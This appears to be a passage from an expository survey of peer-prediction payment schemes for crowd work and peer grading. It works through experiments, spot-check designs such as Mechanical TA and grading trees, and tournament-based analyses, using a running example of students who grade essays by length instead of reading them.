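In one of these, Shaw, Horton and Chen asked workers to classify the content of a website under many incentives, and the schemes based on agreement worked best. In another, John, Loewenstein and Prelec surveyed psychologists anonymously about questionable research practices. Psychologists surveyed with the Bayesian truth serum, which rewards answers that turn out to be more common than respondents predicted, admitted to such practices more often than a control group. In a study outside that list, Huang and Fu paid workers to count the nouns in a list of 30 English words. A bonus for matching a randomly chosen worker improved accuracy more than a bonus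 for matching the known answer.

None of these three studies tests whether people coordinate on an answer that takes little effort. Faltings, Pu and colleagues (2014) point out in *Incentives to Counter Bias in Human Computation* that the possible answers in the website and noun tasks were about equally likely, so workers had no obvious answer to fall back on. The survey of psychologists was about their willingness to admit something they already knew.

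Faltings and his co-authors, whose experiment is the third on the list, deliberately supplied an obvious answer. Their workers counted the cameras, phones and binoculars in a photograph of a crowd. The correct count was 34, but the instructions for some workers said that earlier data showed an average of 60 devices per image. In the main experiment, the researchers posted 100 tasks for each combination of payment and instructions, and they discarded answers from anyone who had already counted the same photograph. They then measured how far the workers' average count was from 34:

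| Payment | Error without a hint | Error with the hint of 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Flat 5 cents | 1.07 | 5.63 |
| Flat 1 cent | 0.15 | 2.84 |
| 1 cent, plus 4 for a "reasonable count" | 2.25 | 6.66 |
| 1 cent, plus 4 for matching another worker | 0.35 | 3.34 |
| 1 cent, plus 6 for a match away from 60 or 1 for a match near it | Not tested | 0.80 |
| Bayesian truth serum | 7.23 | 11.74 |

The payment in the fifth row is a simplified version of the Peer Truth Serum, which divides the reward for a match by how common the answer is expected to be. Workers tempted to answer 60 could earn only a cent by matching on it, and their average came within one device of the truth. The error was significantly smaller than with a flat 5 cents (p = 0.009), but the advantage over plain matching was less certain (p = 0.06). The Bayesian truth serum did worst, although its wording came from the study by Shaw, Horton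 and Chen. More than a quarter of the workers under it found the task difficult, compared with 9% under the other payments.

Part of the improvement may have nothing to do with matching. With the hint, workers paid a flat 1 cent were much more accurate than those paid a flat 5 cents, and slightly more accurate than those paid for plain matching. The researchers ran the 1-cent version to check whether the advertised pay had affected who took the job, and concluded that it didn't explain their results. But the error fell from 5.63 with a flat 5 cents to 2.84 with a flat 1 cent, which is more than half of the drop from 5.63 to 0.80 under the Peer Truth Serum. An average can also look accurate because high and low counts cancel out, though the counts under the Peer Truth Serum peaked clearly at the right number.

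The hint also didn't produce the coordination seen in the candy experiment. If everyone had copied the 60, the average would have been 26 too high, and under plain matching all would have earned the bonus. The actual error was 3.34. Under flat pay, counts moved towards 60 but didn't bunch there, so the hint seems to have influenced workers' counts more than it replaced counting. Faltings and colleagues criticise the candy experiment as a repeated game that required little effort, unlike ordinary crowd work. Their own workers answered once, had a real task to do and couldn't see whether others were copying the hint.

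This experiment comes closest to testing coordination on a constant answer. The hint is an average for all images, so a worker who relied on it would give the same count for every photograph. The researchers could reduce the reward for answers near 60 only because they had supplied that number themselves. They describe an extension by Radanovic and Faltings that estimates how common each answer is from a group of similar tasks, so the designer doesn't need to know the bias in advance. That should help with a constant such as 60, but as the essay example showed, it wouldn't stop students from grading by length.

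### What a multi-task payment would change

The ESP game, the candy experiment and the counting task all used single-task payments. The noun-counting study and the survey of psychologists did too, because a plain bonus for matching and the Bayesian truth serum both score each question separately. These results are therefore only indirect evidence about multi-task payments.

In the candy game, two honest players hold the same candy in 63% of rounds, and their reports from different rounds match 50.5% of the time. Under the CA payment, they would therefore earn an average of 0.125. Always claiming M&M's, which did so well in the experiment, would earn nothing.

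Players could exploit the CA payment by using the round number. If everyone claimed M&M's in odd rounds and gummy bears in even ones, their answers would always match within a round and would match across rounds about half the time. That would earn them about 0.5, four times as much as honest answers would. It's unclear whether strangers would find such a pattern. In the third condition, three players out of four could have earned $1.50 a round if one had agreed to differ from the rest, but fewer than 5% of groups managed it. Raters can grade by length without making any such arrangement.

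The deduction would change little in the ESP game. Players can choose from thousands of words, so they seldom type the same word for two different images. "Black" made up 3.3% of all labels in Google's version. If each player typed one word per image and chose "black" that often, a player who typed it would lose about 0.03 to the deduction. A match on "tree" would also keep nearly all its value, and typing "oak" would still score lower on average than typing "tree". The ESP game is therefore the most relevant of these cases to grading by length, even though its players never faced a multi-task payment.

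In *Practical Peer Prediction for Peer Assessment*, Shnayder and Parkes applied several payment rules, including the CA payment, to three million peer assessments from the online course platform edX, and examined what happens when participants coordinate on signals that carry little information. Because the payments were simulated, the results can show what students would earn by coordinating this way, but not whether they would do it. Testing that would require an experiment that gives people an easily observed feature that varies from item to item and pays them by a multi-task rule, and none of these studies did both.

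## Teaching assistants as a check: how much trusted grading is needed

The impossibility theorems cover payment rules that use only the raters' own reports. A teacher who employs teaching assistants (TAs) can also have a TA grade some of the essays and compare the students' grades with the TA's. A student who grades by length will then sometimes be compared with someone who has read the essay. This is a spot check, and the TA's grade is a trusted report. Trusted reports are expensive, and if TAs had to grade nearly every essay, there would be little reason to ask the students for grades.

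### Two ways to pay for unchecked essays

Gao and colleagues compare two designs. In both, a TA grades a randomly chosen share p of the essays, and students don't know in advance which ones. One TA grade can be used to check every student who graded that essay. For a checked essay, both designs pay students according to how well their grade fits the TA's. For an unchecked essay, the hybrid design pays by peer prediction, for example with the CA payment, while the flat-pay design pays every student a fixed amount W, whatever grade they gave.

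The hybrid looks like the better use of information, because flat pay ignores what classmates reported. But flat pay makes a student's decision very simple. If reading an essay costs c, the student's average earnings per essay are

reading: p × (checked reward for careful grades) + (1 − p) × W − c

grading by length: p × (checked reward for length grades) + (1 − p) × W

The fixed amount appears in both lines, so it makes no difference to the choice. The two lines are equal when

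p = c / (checked reward for careful grades − checked reward for length grades)

and reading pays better at any higher share. Nothing in the formula depends on what other students do. Careful grading is then a dominant strategy, meaning that it is a student's best choice however the rest of the class behaves, and there is no tipping point.

For the checked reward, Gao and colleagues adapt the CA payment. A student earns 1 for matching the TA on the checked essay, and loses 1 if their grade on another essay matches the TA's grade on a different one. In the essay example, careful readers are right 80% of the time and length graders 70% of the time, and grades on different essays match half the time. If the TAs never make mistakes, a careful reader earns an average of 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.30 on a checked essay, and a length grader earns 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.20, a difference of 0.10. If the effort of reading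 an essay is worth 0.03 to a student, the TAs must grade 0.03 / 0.10 = 30% of the essays to make careful reading worthwhile.

### Why the hybrid needs more checks

Under the hybrid, the unchecked essays matter, because two length graders earn 0.50 on each of them and two careful readers earn only 0.18. The average earnings per essay are

everyone reads: 0.30p + 0.18(1 − p) − 0.03

everyone grades by length: 0.20p + 0.50(1 − p)

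Compared with grading by length, reading gains 0.10 on each essay the TAs check and loses 0.32 on each one they don't. If the TAs check a fraction p of the essays, the two are equal when 0.10p − 0.32(1 − p) = 0.03, which gives 0.42p = 0.35, or p = 83%. The TAs have to grade five essays in six before students prefer a class of careful readers to a class of length graders.

The teacher could instead try to eliminate the equilibrium in which everyone grades by length, by checking so often that a student would start reading even if all the others didn't. On an unchecked essay, the only student who reads earns 0.12, compared with 0.50 for grading by length, so the condition is 0.10p − 0.38(1 − p) = 0.03. This gives 0.48p = 0.41, or p = 85%. In Dasgupta and Ghosh's model, any chance of comparison with a trusted rater was enough to stop universal coin-tossing from being an equilibrium. Universal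 grading by length is much harder to eliminate, because a student who stops doing it gives up a large payment.

Theorem 3 in the same paper generalises this comparison. Suppose careful reporting took no effort and nobody checked any reports. If the cheap-signal equilibrium would exist under those conditions and pay raters at least as well as the truthful one, then the hybrid never needs a smaller share of checks than flat pay, however much effort careful reporting actually takes. The share needed is the one that makes the truthful equilibrium Pareto dominant under the hybrid, and the one that makes careful reporting dominant under flat pay.

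The proof follows the two calculations above. To make the truthful equilibrium Pareto dominant, the hybrid must either eliminate the cheap-signal equilibrium or pay less for it than for honest work. Either way, the checks have to compensate raters for their effort and for what they lose on unchecked items by not reporting the cheap signal. Under flat pay, raters lose nothing on unchecked items, so the checks only have to cover the effort. Gao and colleagues explain that peer prediction can only motivate raters as a group, so the hybrid has to move the whole group away from the behavior that pays it most, while flat pay only requires motivating each rater individually.

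They checked all the universal payment rules they knew of and found that the condition holds for each, assuming a low-effort signal that looks the same to everyone and is equally likely to be any of the possible answers. For rules under which raters also predict each other's reports, they assumed that the formula scoring those predictions treats all answers alike.

The condition can fail when the cheap signal is noisy. If the only cheap feature were the vague impression of style from the earlier example, the truthful equilibrium would already pay the most, and the hybrid would need no checks. Flat pay would still need a 10% check rate, assuming that style is unrelated to quality.

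Under the theorem, a teacher who only wants careful grading to be an equilibrium needs no checks in the essay example. Checking 30% of the essays under the hybrid would raise the tipping point from about 7% of a student's peers to 14%. With flat pay and slightly more than 30% of the essays checked, students have a reason to read even if everyone else grades by length.

If the TAs can check only 10%, the hybrid becomes the better scheme. Flat pay then gives nobody enough reason to read, while the hybrid still rewards reading as long as no more than about 9% of peers grade by length. Later work on tournaments makes the stronger claim that peer prediction can be worth many spot checks.

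### Bigger rewards, fewer checks

The 30% and 83% assume that the reward on a checked essay stays fixed. If the teacher triples it, careful readers earn 0.90 and length graders 0.60. Flat pay then needs 0.03 / 0.30 = 10%. For the hybrid, the condition becomes 0.30p − 0.32(1 − p) = 0.03, which gives about 56%. Larger multiples reduce both further:

| Reward on checked essays | Share to check under flat pay | Share to check under the hybrid |
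|---|---|---|
| As in the example | 30% | 83% |
| Multiplied by 3 | 10% | 56% |
| Multiplied by 10 | 3% | 27% |
| Multiplied by 30 | 1% | 11% |

Tripling all of the hybrid's payments, including those on unchecked essays, would help much less, because it would also raise the reward for agreeing on length. The requirement would fall only to 79%, and no multiplier could bring it below 76%.

In theory, then, a teacher could check very few essays by attaching high stakes to each check, but in practice the stakes are limited. Zarkoob, Fu and Leyton-Brown (2019), in *Report-Sensitive Spot-Checking in Peer-Grading Systems*, point out that the share of a course grade that depends on peer review is often fixed. De Alfaro, Shavlovsky and Polychronopoulos (2015), in *Incentives for Truthful Peer Grading*, warn that heavy penalties make students unhappy.

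Students would have reason to complain, because a single check is weak evidence of whether a student did the work. A careful reader loses the full amount on 10% of checked essays, because the grade is wrong 20% of the time and the deduction applies in half of those cases. A student who grades by length loses it on 15%. Luck averages out when each student has many checked essays, but if the teacher checks 1% of the essays and multiplies the reward by 30, many of the students who lose heavily will have read every essay they graded.

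Gao and colleagues' model assumes that the designer doesn't care how much reward she hands out, which is reasonable for points or badges but less so for wages. Their later summary, *Incentivizing Evaluation with Peer Prediction and Limited Access to Ground Truth*, lists how to keep both checks and rewards low as an open problem.

### When length predicts the TA's grade

The formula divides by the gap between what careful grades and cheap grades earn on a checked essay. The better length predicts quality, the smaller this gap becomes:

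| How often length matches quality | Share to check under flat pay | Share to check under the hybrid |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 56% |
| 60% | 15% | 67% |
| 70% | 30% | 83% |
| 75% | 60% | 95% |
| 80% | No share is enough | No share is enough |

When length is right more than 77% of the time, students would rather grade by length even if they knew that a TA would grade every essay, because reading would add less to their reward than the 0.03 they lose in effort. Gao and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that a rater who is certain of a check prefers to make the effort. They remark that if a low-effort signal predicted quality perfectly, the designer wouldn't want raters to make the effort anyway. But the teacher has a problem well before length predicts quality perfectly. When it is right 80% of the time, she would still gain from careful reading, as before, but larger rewards don't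 help because length grades earn as much as careful ones on every check.

Mistakes by the TAs also shrink the gap between careful readers and students who grade by length. If a TA is right 90% of the time and errs at random, a careful reader matches the TA on 74% of essays and a length grader on 66%. With flat pay, TAs then need to grade 37.5% of the essays instead of 30%. A TA in a hurry who favours long essays would do more harm, because students who grade by length would match that TA more often. The theory allows trusted reports to be noisy but assumes they aren't biased, so it doesn't cover a TA who favours the same feature as the students.

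### Mechanical TA: flat pay in a real course

A version of the flat-pay design was in use before the theory appeared. *Mechanical TA* (Wright, Thornton and Leyton-Brown, 2015) describes three years of peer grading in a computer science course at the University of British Columbia. About 70 students each wrote a 300-word essay nearly every week, too many for the TAs to grade alone.

Students begin as "supervised" reviewers. A TA grades every essay they review and marks every review they write, and their own grades for the essays don't count. Once their average review mark passes a threshold, they become "independent". Each essay in the independent group receives the median of three students' grades, and each review earns full marks unless a TA checks it. Unchecked reviews therefore earn a flat reward that doesn't depend on what the other reviewers wrote.

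TAs check some essays at random and every essay with a grade above a set level, which was 80% in the 2013 course. The second rule catches students who avoid work by giving everything a high grade. Students can appeal against a grade by explaining in at least 100 words why it is unfair. If a TA finds a poor review, the TA can also mark the student's earlier reviews. Students therefore have more to lose from each check, and TAs do no extra work for students whose reviews are sound.

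TAs also read the written justifications that reviewers must give for their scores on argument, subject, evidence and English. A student who has only noticed an essay's length may guess the right grade but will find it harder to write a convincing justification. If TAs could always detect grading by length, it would earn nothing on a checked essay, and the share of essays they need to check in the example would fall from 30% to 10%. In the successor system, *Mechanical TA 2* (2021), the TA first grades the essay with the students' rubric, then uses a separate rubric to mark each student's review out of ten.

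The division into two groups seems to have worked. In 2013, the TAs judged independent students' reviews to be clearly better than supervised students' reviews. Nearly a third of the class became independent after the first assignment, everyone had done so by the end of term, and all but one stayed independent once promoted. In 2011, when promotion was easier, many students had to return to supervision after checks and appeals.

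Wright and colleagues' results are evidence that TAs can identify good reviewers, and they are consistent with the idea that occasional checks keep reviewers careful. But the study had no comparison group whose reviews went unchecked, so we can't tell how much the checks contributed. The paper also doesn't prove any guarantee about incentives.

TAs have the most work at the start, when every student is supervised. In 2013, the course introduced practice essays for which four TAs had already agreed on a grade, so that students could qualify before the first assignment. No students qualified, so the TAs had to mark every essay and review that week. Students got closer to the agreed grades as they practised, and exam results were higher than in earlier years, though the grading rubric had also become much more detailed. In a later paper also called *Mechanical TA 2*, Zarkoob and Leyton-Brown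 (2024) describe algorithms that estimate how well each student grades and use those estimates to direct the TAs' checks. They tested the system over four offerings of a large undergraduate course.

### A tree of graders

If TAs check a fixed share of the grading, their work grows with the class. De Alfaro and colleagues wanted a scheme in which the instructor's work stays the same however many students enrol. In one class of 83 students that used their online tool, CrowdGrader, without checks, the share of students who gave every submission the maximum grade had reached 60% by the thirteenth assignment. Diligent reviewers were losing marks for disagreeing with the rest.

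Their first remedy was a hybrid that compares a student's grade with the instructor's where there is one, and otherwise with the average of the other students' grades. They kept the peer comparison partly for fairness, because without it a student's mark would depend on whether the instructor happened to pick an essay that student had graded. Each essay the instructor grades can be used to check several students. In a class of 100 where everyone reviews five submissions, the instructor can grade 13 and check about half the students on at least one.

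The share of students who gave only maximum grades fell from 24.3% to 11.3% after instructors could add their own grades. The first figure comes from 93 assignments and the second from 31 on which instructors used the option, so the classes may have differed in other ways. De Alfaro and colleagues conclude that unjustified top grades had effectively stopped. Yet when instructors reviewed top grades, their own grades were within 5% of the students' grade only 62.7% of the time. The drop also concerns only students who gave every submission the same grade, so it provides little evidence about students who grade by a feature that varies between submissions.

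The second remedy places students in a tree, with the instructor at the top. Each person shares one submission with each student directly below, and the lower student's reviewing mark depends on how far their two grades for it differ. The lower student doesn't know which submission this is. Everyone does the same kind of reviewing, so students higher up don't have to evaluate reviews. If everyone grades five submissions and supervises five students, the instructor's five grades support 5 students on the first level, 25 on the second and 125 on the third. A fourth level would add 625 students without adding to the instructor's work.

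De Alfaro and colleagues prove that truthful grading is the only equilibrium when grading takes no effort. The instructor grades truthfully, so a student on the first level of the tree does best by matching the instructor. Students on the second level then know that the person above them is truthful, and the same reasoning applies at each level below. When grading takes effort, the punishment for being caught must exceed K times the effort saved, where K is the number of submissions each student grades, because the person above also grades only one of the K.

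The proof assumes that grades can depend on a submission only through its quality, which rules out grading by length. De Alfaro and colleagues defend this assumption by arguing that students would never agree in advance on a scheme, such as grading by a hash, that gave some of them arbitrarily low grades, but this argument doesn't cover grading by length.

The tree can still keep students from grading by length if the rewards are high enough. With K = 5 and the payments from the essay example, a first-level student has a one-in-five chance that a given essay is the shared one. Flat pay needed a 30% chance, so the rewards must be at least 1.5 times as large. Students further down are compared with a careful student, who is sometimes wrong. Against that student, reading earns 0.18 and grading by length earns 0.12, so the rewards must be 2.5 times as large. The argument then still holds at each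 level down the tree, because nobody's pay depends on students at their own level.

The incentive to read the work passes down the hierarchy only while everyone higher up keeps reading. If one first-level student grades by length, the five students below earn more by doing the same, and the problem spreads to everyone under them. *Incentives for Truthful Evaluations*, a later paper by de Alfaro, Faella and colleagues (2016), shows that its hierarchical schemes tolerate some less able workers if enough of the others are proficient.

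Gao and colleagues also show that workers need to know their level in the tree before they start, but nothing else about the tree. If students in a large class didn't know their levels, each would expect to be checked against another student rather than the instructor, and everyone grading by length could again be an equilibrium. The scheme therefore has to treat students differently and tell them so, which Gao and colleagues regard as a significant restriction. The CrowdGrader figures come from the first remedy, so they aren't evidence about how students behave in a tree.

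### Checking some grades more often than others

Gao and colleagues check every report with the same probability. Zarkoob and colleagues show that a teacher can often reduce TA work by making the chance of a check depend on the grade the student gave. In their model, there are two possible grades, and a student earns a reward R for matching the TA on a checked essay and nothing otherwise.

In one of the paper's examples, 80% of the essays are good, students and TAs are each right 90% of the time, and R is 25 times the cost of reading. A student who writes "good" without reading matches the TA on 74% of essays, compared with 82% for a careful student. Because that gap is small, the TA must grade half the essays if the checking rate is fixed. Under the best report-sensitive scheme, the teacher checks about 10% of students who write "good" and 29% of those who write "weak". Only checked students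 can earn anything, so students who always write "good" without reading seldom can. With three students per essay, the TA grades only 18% of the essays under this scheme.

This is the opposite of Mechanical TA's rule of checking high grades most, because the payments differ. An unchecked review earns full marks in Mechanical TA, so a check can only lower the student's mark, whereas an unchecked report earns nothing in this model, so a check gives the student a chance to earn something.

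Zarkoob and colleagues prove that the scheme makes careful grading dominant with the least possible TA work, even compared with schemes that take all the students' grades into account. It sometimes uses a TA's grade to check only some of the students. If one student writes "weak" and two write "good", the teacher may have the TA grade the essay to check the first student but not apply the result to the other two. Applying every TA grade to every student who graded the essay would increase the overall workload, because students would gain more by writing "good" without reading. The saving shrinks as more students grade each essay, and with ten, the TA grades 23%. It disappears when both grades are equally common, as in the main essay example.

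The saving depends partly on the model's assumption that students who don't read have no easily seen feature, such as length, to grade by. Suppose that, in the same example, 80% of the good essays and 40% of the weak ones are long, and that the TAs' mistakes are unrelated to length. A student who grades by length writes "weak" on short essays and so gets more of the profitable checks than one who always writes "good". At rates of 10% and 29%, grading by length now earns more than reading. Doubling both rates would fix this, but the TA would then have to grade about 36% of the essays. The fixed rate of 50% needs no adjustment, because a student who grades by length matches the TA less often than one who always writes "good". Report-sensitive checks still save work here, but less than half as much as before.

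### Questions with known answers

Companies that hire crowds of workers often prepare the trusted reports in advance. They mix in tasks whose answers they already know and judge workers on those tasks. If workers can't tell which tasks these are, the formula for flat pay applies, with p as the share of known-answer tasks. In the essay example, 30% of the essays students grade would have to be ones that somebody had already graded. This takes less TA time if the same essays can serve for many students, but students spend effort on essays that need no more grades. Wright and colleagues planned to try this by slipping their practice essays into independent students' ordinary assignments.

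De Alfaro and colleagues point out in their 2016 paper that workers can learn to recognise known-answer tasks by comparing the tasks they received, since a task that many of them share is probably a test. Students in the same class can do this easily when a submission has a memorable feature. They can then read only the test essays and grade the others by length. If 30% of the essays are tests and students recognise half of them, each remaining essay has only an 18% chance of being a test. The teacher would have to raise the share of tests to about 46% to restore the incentive. If students recognise all the tests, no share is enough. A spot check that the TA chooses after the students have submitted their grades avoids this problem, because there is no test to recognise while they are grading.

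Supplying enough known answers is also difficult. For homework, a teacher would need new ones for each assignment and couldn't prepare them until students had handed in their work. De Alfaro and colleagues describe an attempt to produce them with less work, in which a task becomes a known-answer task once several workers who did well on the original tests agree about it. This is risky when workers can agree by using an easily observed feature such as length. If they recognised the original tests and graded everything else by length, their length-based grades would become known answers, and careful workers would lose marks for disagreeing.

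According to Zarkoob and colleagues' summary, Goel and Faltings's 2019 mechanism, Deep Bayesian Trust, uses tasks with known answers to give a small group of workers a reason to grade well, then uses that group's reports on other tasks to judge everyone else. This resembles the tree, with an answer key in place of the instructor. Its guarantee is stronger than an equilibrium in which each worker relies on the others to be honest, but it depends on each worker using the same strategy on every task. A worker who reads the tasks that look like tests and glances at the rest violates this assumption. If workers in the first group did this, their reports on ordinary tasks would contain the low-effort signal, and the mechanism would use those reports to judge everyone else.

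## Tournaments among workers: when is peer prediction worth as much as spot checks?

Peer prediction compares better with spot checks if an employer pays workers according to how they rank. Grant Schoenebeck and several co-authors studied this for crowd work, where workers are paid money and can put in any amount of effort between none and full. In their simulations, peer prediction motivated workers as much as checking a fifth of the tasks did, and in some later simulations as much as checking more than half. Gao and colleagues had concluded that adding peer prediction to spot checks doesn't reduce the checking needed and can increase it. Much of the disagreement is about what workers do when they aren't trying.

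### Why paying by score is expensive

*High-Effort Crowds* (Zhang and Schoenebeck, 2023) starts from a problem with paying workers a fixed amount per point. Suppose a worker who makes full effort scores 10 on average, one who makes 90% of the effort scores 9.9, and the last tenth of the effort costs the worker $1. The employer has to pay $10 per point to make that last tenth worthwhile, so a worker at full effort earns $100 on average for $10 of effort. The employer could deduct $90 from everyone, but workers with unlucky scores would then owe money.

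A tournament avoids this by ranking workers by score and paying a fixed prize for each rank. Points that every worker earns no longer cost the employer anything, because only differences between scores affect the ranking. No prize is negative, and the employer knows the total bill in advance.

If workers care only about their average earnings, a single prize for the top scorer is usually cheapest, as long as it covers everyone's effort on average. If ten workers compete for an $80 prize and the effort costs each of them $10, they lose $2 each on average and will eventually leave. Raising the top prize would change how hard they work, so the employer has to spread the extra money over more ranks. The employer also needs more than one prize if workers dislike risk or losses.

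Ranking workers can give them a new reason to misreport. Under a rule such as the CA payment, misreporting lowers a worker's average score, but it can also make the score more variable, which helps when only first place is paid. Zhang and Schoenebeck propose adding random noise to everyone's score so that a worker gains little from extra variability. They describe noise with five times the original standard deviation as reasonably small, though it would make the scores about five times less informative about effort. Most of the scoring rules they simulated resisted such misreporting fairly well. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* develops rules with a stronger guarantee of honesty, which covers fixed bonuses for passing a threshold but not tournaments, because a dishonest worker might still rank higher by changing how the workers' scores vary together.

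### Sensitivity

How much a tournament costs depends on how clearly scores reflect effort. Zhang and Schoenebeck measure this by

sensitivity = (change in a worker's mean score per unit of effort) / (standard deviation of the score)

Take a student who grades 50 essays in a class where everyone else reads carefully, and suppose for now that students who don't read toss a coin. Reading all the essays instead of none raises the student's average CA payment from 0 to 0.18. Luck gives that average a standard deviation of about 0.066, so the sensitivity is about 2.7. With 200 essays per student, the standard deviation would halve and the sensitivity would be about 5.5.

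Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Spot Check Equivalence*, work through a contest between two workers for one prize, which shows why sensitivity saves money. An effort of e costs a worker e², and scores follow a bell curve. When both workers make the same effort, a small increase by one of them raises that worker's chance of winning by about 0.28 × sensitivity × the increase. The last bit of effort costs 2e per unit, so the prize must satisfy

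prize × 0.28 × sensitivity = 2e, or prize ≈ 7.1e / sensitivity

For an effort of 0.6, the prize is about 4.3 at a sensitivity of 1 and about 2.1 at a sensitivity of 2. Once the sensitivity reaches about 6, raising it further doesn't lower the prize, because the prize must still cover the two workers' combined effort cost of 0.72.

Zhang and Schoenebeck prove more generally that, for any number of workers and any prizes that never fall as rank improves, a more sensitive score never raises the minimum cost of inducing a given effort. They assume that scores follow a bell curve and that a worker's extra effort shifts their own average score without much changing the spread.

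Zhang and Schoenebeck simulated 52 workers who each labelled 100 of 1,000 tasks. They compared paying a fixed rate per point with a tournament that had a single top prize, adding enough noise to the tournament to remove the gains from the misreporting strategies they considered. The fixed rate cost much more at almost every level of effort, whether the scores came from peer prediction or from spot checks.

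### Converting a score into a share of tasks checked

A sensitivity of 2.7 is hard for an employer to use when deciding whether to hire experts, so Xu and colleagues convert it into a spot check equivalence, the share of tasks a spot-checking scheme would have to check to do as well as the peer prediction score. For a batch of 500 tasks, an equivalence of 50% means that peer prediction motivates workers as much as checking 250 of the tasks against correct answers would.

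The comparison can also use measurement integrity, the average correlation between workers' scores and the quality of their reports, which Burrell and Schoenebeck proposed as a measure of fairness. Xu and colleagues prove that sensitivity and measurement integrity rise and fall together when there are many workers and both scores and quality follow bell curves. An employer who has correct answers for some past tasks could then work out how well a rule motivates workers by checking how fairly it scores them.

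They tested this in a simulation with 50 workers and 500 tasks. Each worker labelled 50 tasks, and each task was labelled by five workers. The tasks had four possible answers, and the error rates came from Mechanical Turk workers' sentiment labels for a set of real tweets. A worker at full effort was right between 67% and 87% of the time, depending on the correct answer. A worker at zero effort picked one of the four answers at random, and intermediate effort mixed the two. Workers earned a fixed amount for each worker they outscored.

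At an effort of 0.6, the CA payment motivated workers slightly less well than checking 50% of the tasks. Output agreement and the Peer Truth Serum did better than checking 60%. When everyone made less effort, the payments were worth fewer spot checks, because peers' reports became too noisy to judge anyone by. The CA payment worked better when each worker did more tasks, which made it easier to estimate how two workers' answers were related.

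Output agreement did well in a simulation that assumes workers report honestly under every payment rule, so the results don't reflect its weakness, which is that it rewards students for calling every essay "good". *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* explains why the CA payment is less sensitive. Its deduction keeps raters honest but contains no information about their effort, and in the version that the paper analyses it also uses up half of the tasks.

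### The reply to "peer prediction makes things worse"

Gao and colleagues subtitled their 2016 paper "Peer-Prediction Makes Things Worse". Xu and colleagues claim to "refute, or at least qualify" this conclusion, and they object to three of the assumptions behind it.

Gao and colleagues add up payments task by task, which is much like paying a fixed rate per point. Xu and colleagues reply that tournaments usually motivate workers at a lower cost. This is a good reason to use tournaments, but it doesn't by itself favour peer prediction, because an employer can rank workers by their spot-checked accuracy just as easily as by their agreement with peers.

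They also object that the reward on a checked task is fixed, although larger rewards would reduce the checking needed. Larger rewards did reduce it in the essay example, but flat pay still needed fewer checks than the hybrid at every reward size, so the objection affects the number of checks more than the ranking of the two schemes.

The most important objection is about workers who make no effort. In Gao and colleagues' model, these workers all see the same signal, so they can agree perfectly. Xu and colleagues argue that this makes Theorem 3 nearly circular. The theorem's condition is that reporting this signal would pay at least as well as careful work even if workers didn't mind the effort. But if they didn't mind the effort, even a tiny share of spot checks would give them a reason to be careful, so the theorem in effect assumes that peer prediction is worth no spot checks.

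That describes the theorem fairly, but students who grade by length easily meet its condition. Xu and colleagues accept that many real settings have signals that take little effort to observe, and that the theorem may therefore be a very strong criticism of peer prediction. Their example is people who label a language model's answers by how authoritative they sound, which is easier than checking whether they are true. Kong and Schoenebeck had already conceded the point in 2018.

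Gao and colleagues compare whole equilibria to find which one raters would prefer as a group, while a spot check equivalence is calculated for one worker who tries slightly less when everyone else's effort is fixed. It can therefore be high in a class where everyone reads, even if the same class would earn more by grading by length.

### Replacing random guesses with length

In the simulation, workers who made no effort chose answers independently and at random. They had no low-effort signal to share, so the figures of 50% and 60% can't show how peer prediction performs when workers have one.

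The essay example can show this. Suppose every student reads a share e of the essays, chosen at random, and grades the rest by length. When a student reads one more essay, she gains 0.06 if the classmate she is compared with has read it and loses 0.38 if the classmate has graded it by length. Effort therefore changes her mean score by

0.06e − 0.38(1 − e) = 0.06 − 0.44(1 − e)

The sensitivity is positive only if the class reads more than about 86% of the essays. Below that, a student who reads more scores lower. Zhang and Schoenebeck rule this out by assuming that more effort never lowers a worker's expected score, however little effort the others make. The assumption is safe when shirkers guess at random, but it fails when they can all see an essay's length.

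The table gives the spot check equivalence of the CA payment in this class. Each grade is compared with one classmate's, and the spot checks use TAs who never make mistakes, so the figures aren't directly comparable with those from the simulation.

| Share of essays everyone reads | Unread essays graded by coin toss | Unread essays graded by length (using sensitivity) | Unread essays graded by length (using measurement integrity) |
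|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 26% | 26% | 26% |
| 90% | 23% | 2% | 25% |
| 80% | 19% | None: reading lowers the score | 22% |
| 60% | 11% | None: reading lowers the score | 16% |

When every classmate reads every essay, the CA payment is worth as much as spot-checking about a quarter of the essays, whichever shortcut a student might take. Careful classmates then act as slightly unreliable TAs. If the class starts to skip one essay in ten, the payment loses almost all of this value when students grade the skipped essays by length, but very little when they grade them by coin toss.

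Measurement integrity, shown in the last column, can be misleading. With coin tosses, it gives exactly the same equivalences as sensitivity, as Xu and colleagues' theorem predicts. With length, the payment still does well on this measure after the incentive has reversed. In a class that reads 60% of the essays, students' scores correlate at about 0.4 with their accuracy, because a student is more likely both to be right and to match her classmates on an essay whose length fits its quality. The scores therefore look reasonably fair even though any student could raise hers by reading less.

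The theorem fails here because its proof assumes that effort affects a worker's score only by making the reports more accurate. Reading makes a student's grades more accurate but also less like those of classmates who grade by length. Xu and colleagues compared effort levels using measurement integrity, so they could have missed the problem in that comparison even if their simulated shirkers had shared a signal.

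Their method for real data without correct answers has a similar weakness. It replaces some of a worker's reports with random answers, measures how far the score falls, and treats the fall as the effect of less effort. Each replaced grade lowers the score by 0.18 on average in a class where everyone reads, but by 0.50 in a class where everyone grades by length. The method would therefore rate the CA payment as more sensitive to effort in the class where nobody reads. An employer could avoid this by replacing some reports with what the suspected shortcut would produce, such as grades based on length, but would first have to know the shortcut.

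### What larger prizes do

When sensitivity is negative, prizes encourage students to read less. Suppose 50 students each read 60% of their 50 essays and compete for one prize, so each has a 2% chance of winning. A student who cuts her reading to 40% raises her chance to about 4%, and one who increases it to 80% lowers hers to about 1%. Doubling the prize doubles the expected gain from the cut and the expected loss from the increase, so students have a stronger reason to read less. No set of prizes that rewards higher ranks can keep this class reading 60% of the essays.

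Holding the class at 90% is possible but expensive. Suppose each student would need e² in money to make up for the effort of reading a share e of the essays. The single prize then has to be about four times the total needed to compensate the whole class. If students tossed coins for the essays they skipped, a prize equal to that total would be enough. The 90% class is also fragile. If everyone slips to 88%, reading more raises a student's score by less than half as much as before but takes nearly as much effort, so each student has a reason to cut back further. A class that reads everything is safer, provided the prizes are large enough to make the last essay worth reading.

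A tournament removes one attraction of grading by length. The prize money is fixed, so a class of length graders earns no more on average than a class of careful readers, and gains only the effort it saves. But a student who reads the essays while her classmates grade by length would still almost certainly come last, because she would match them on about 31 essays out of 50, while they would match each other on all 50.

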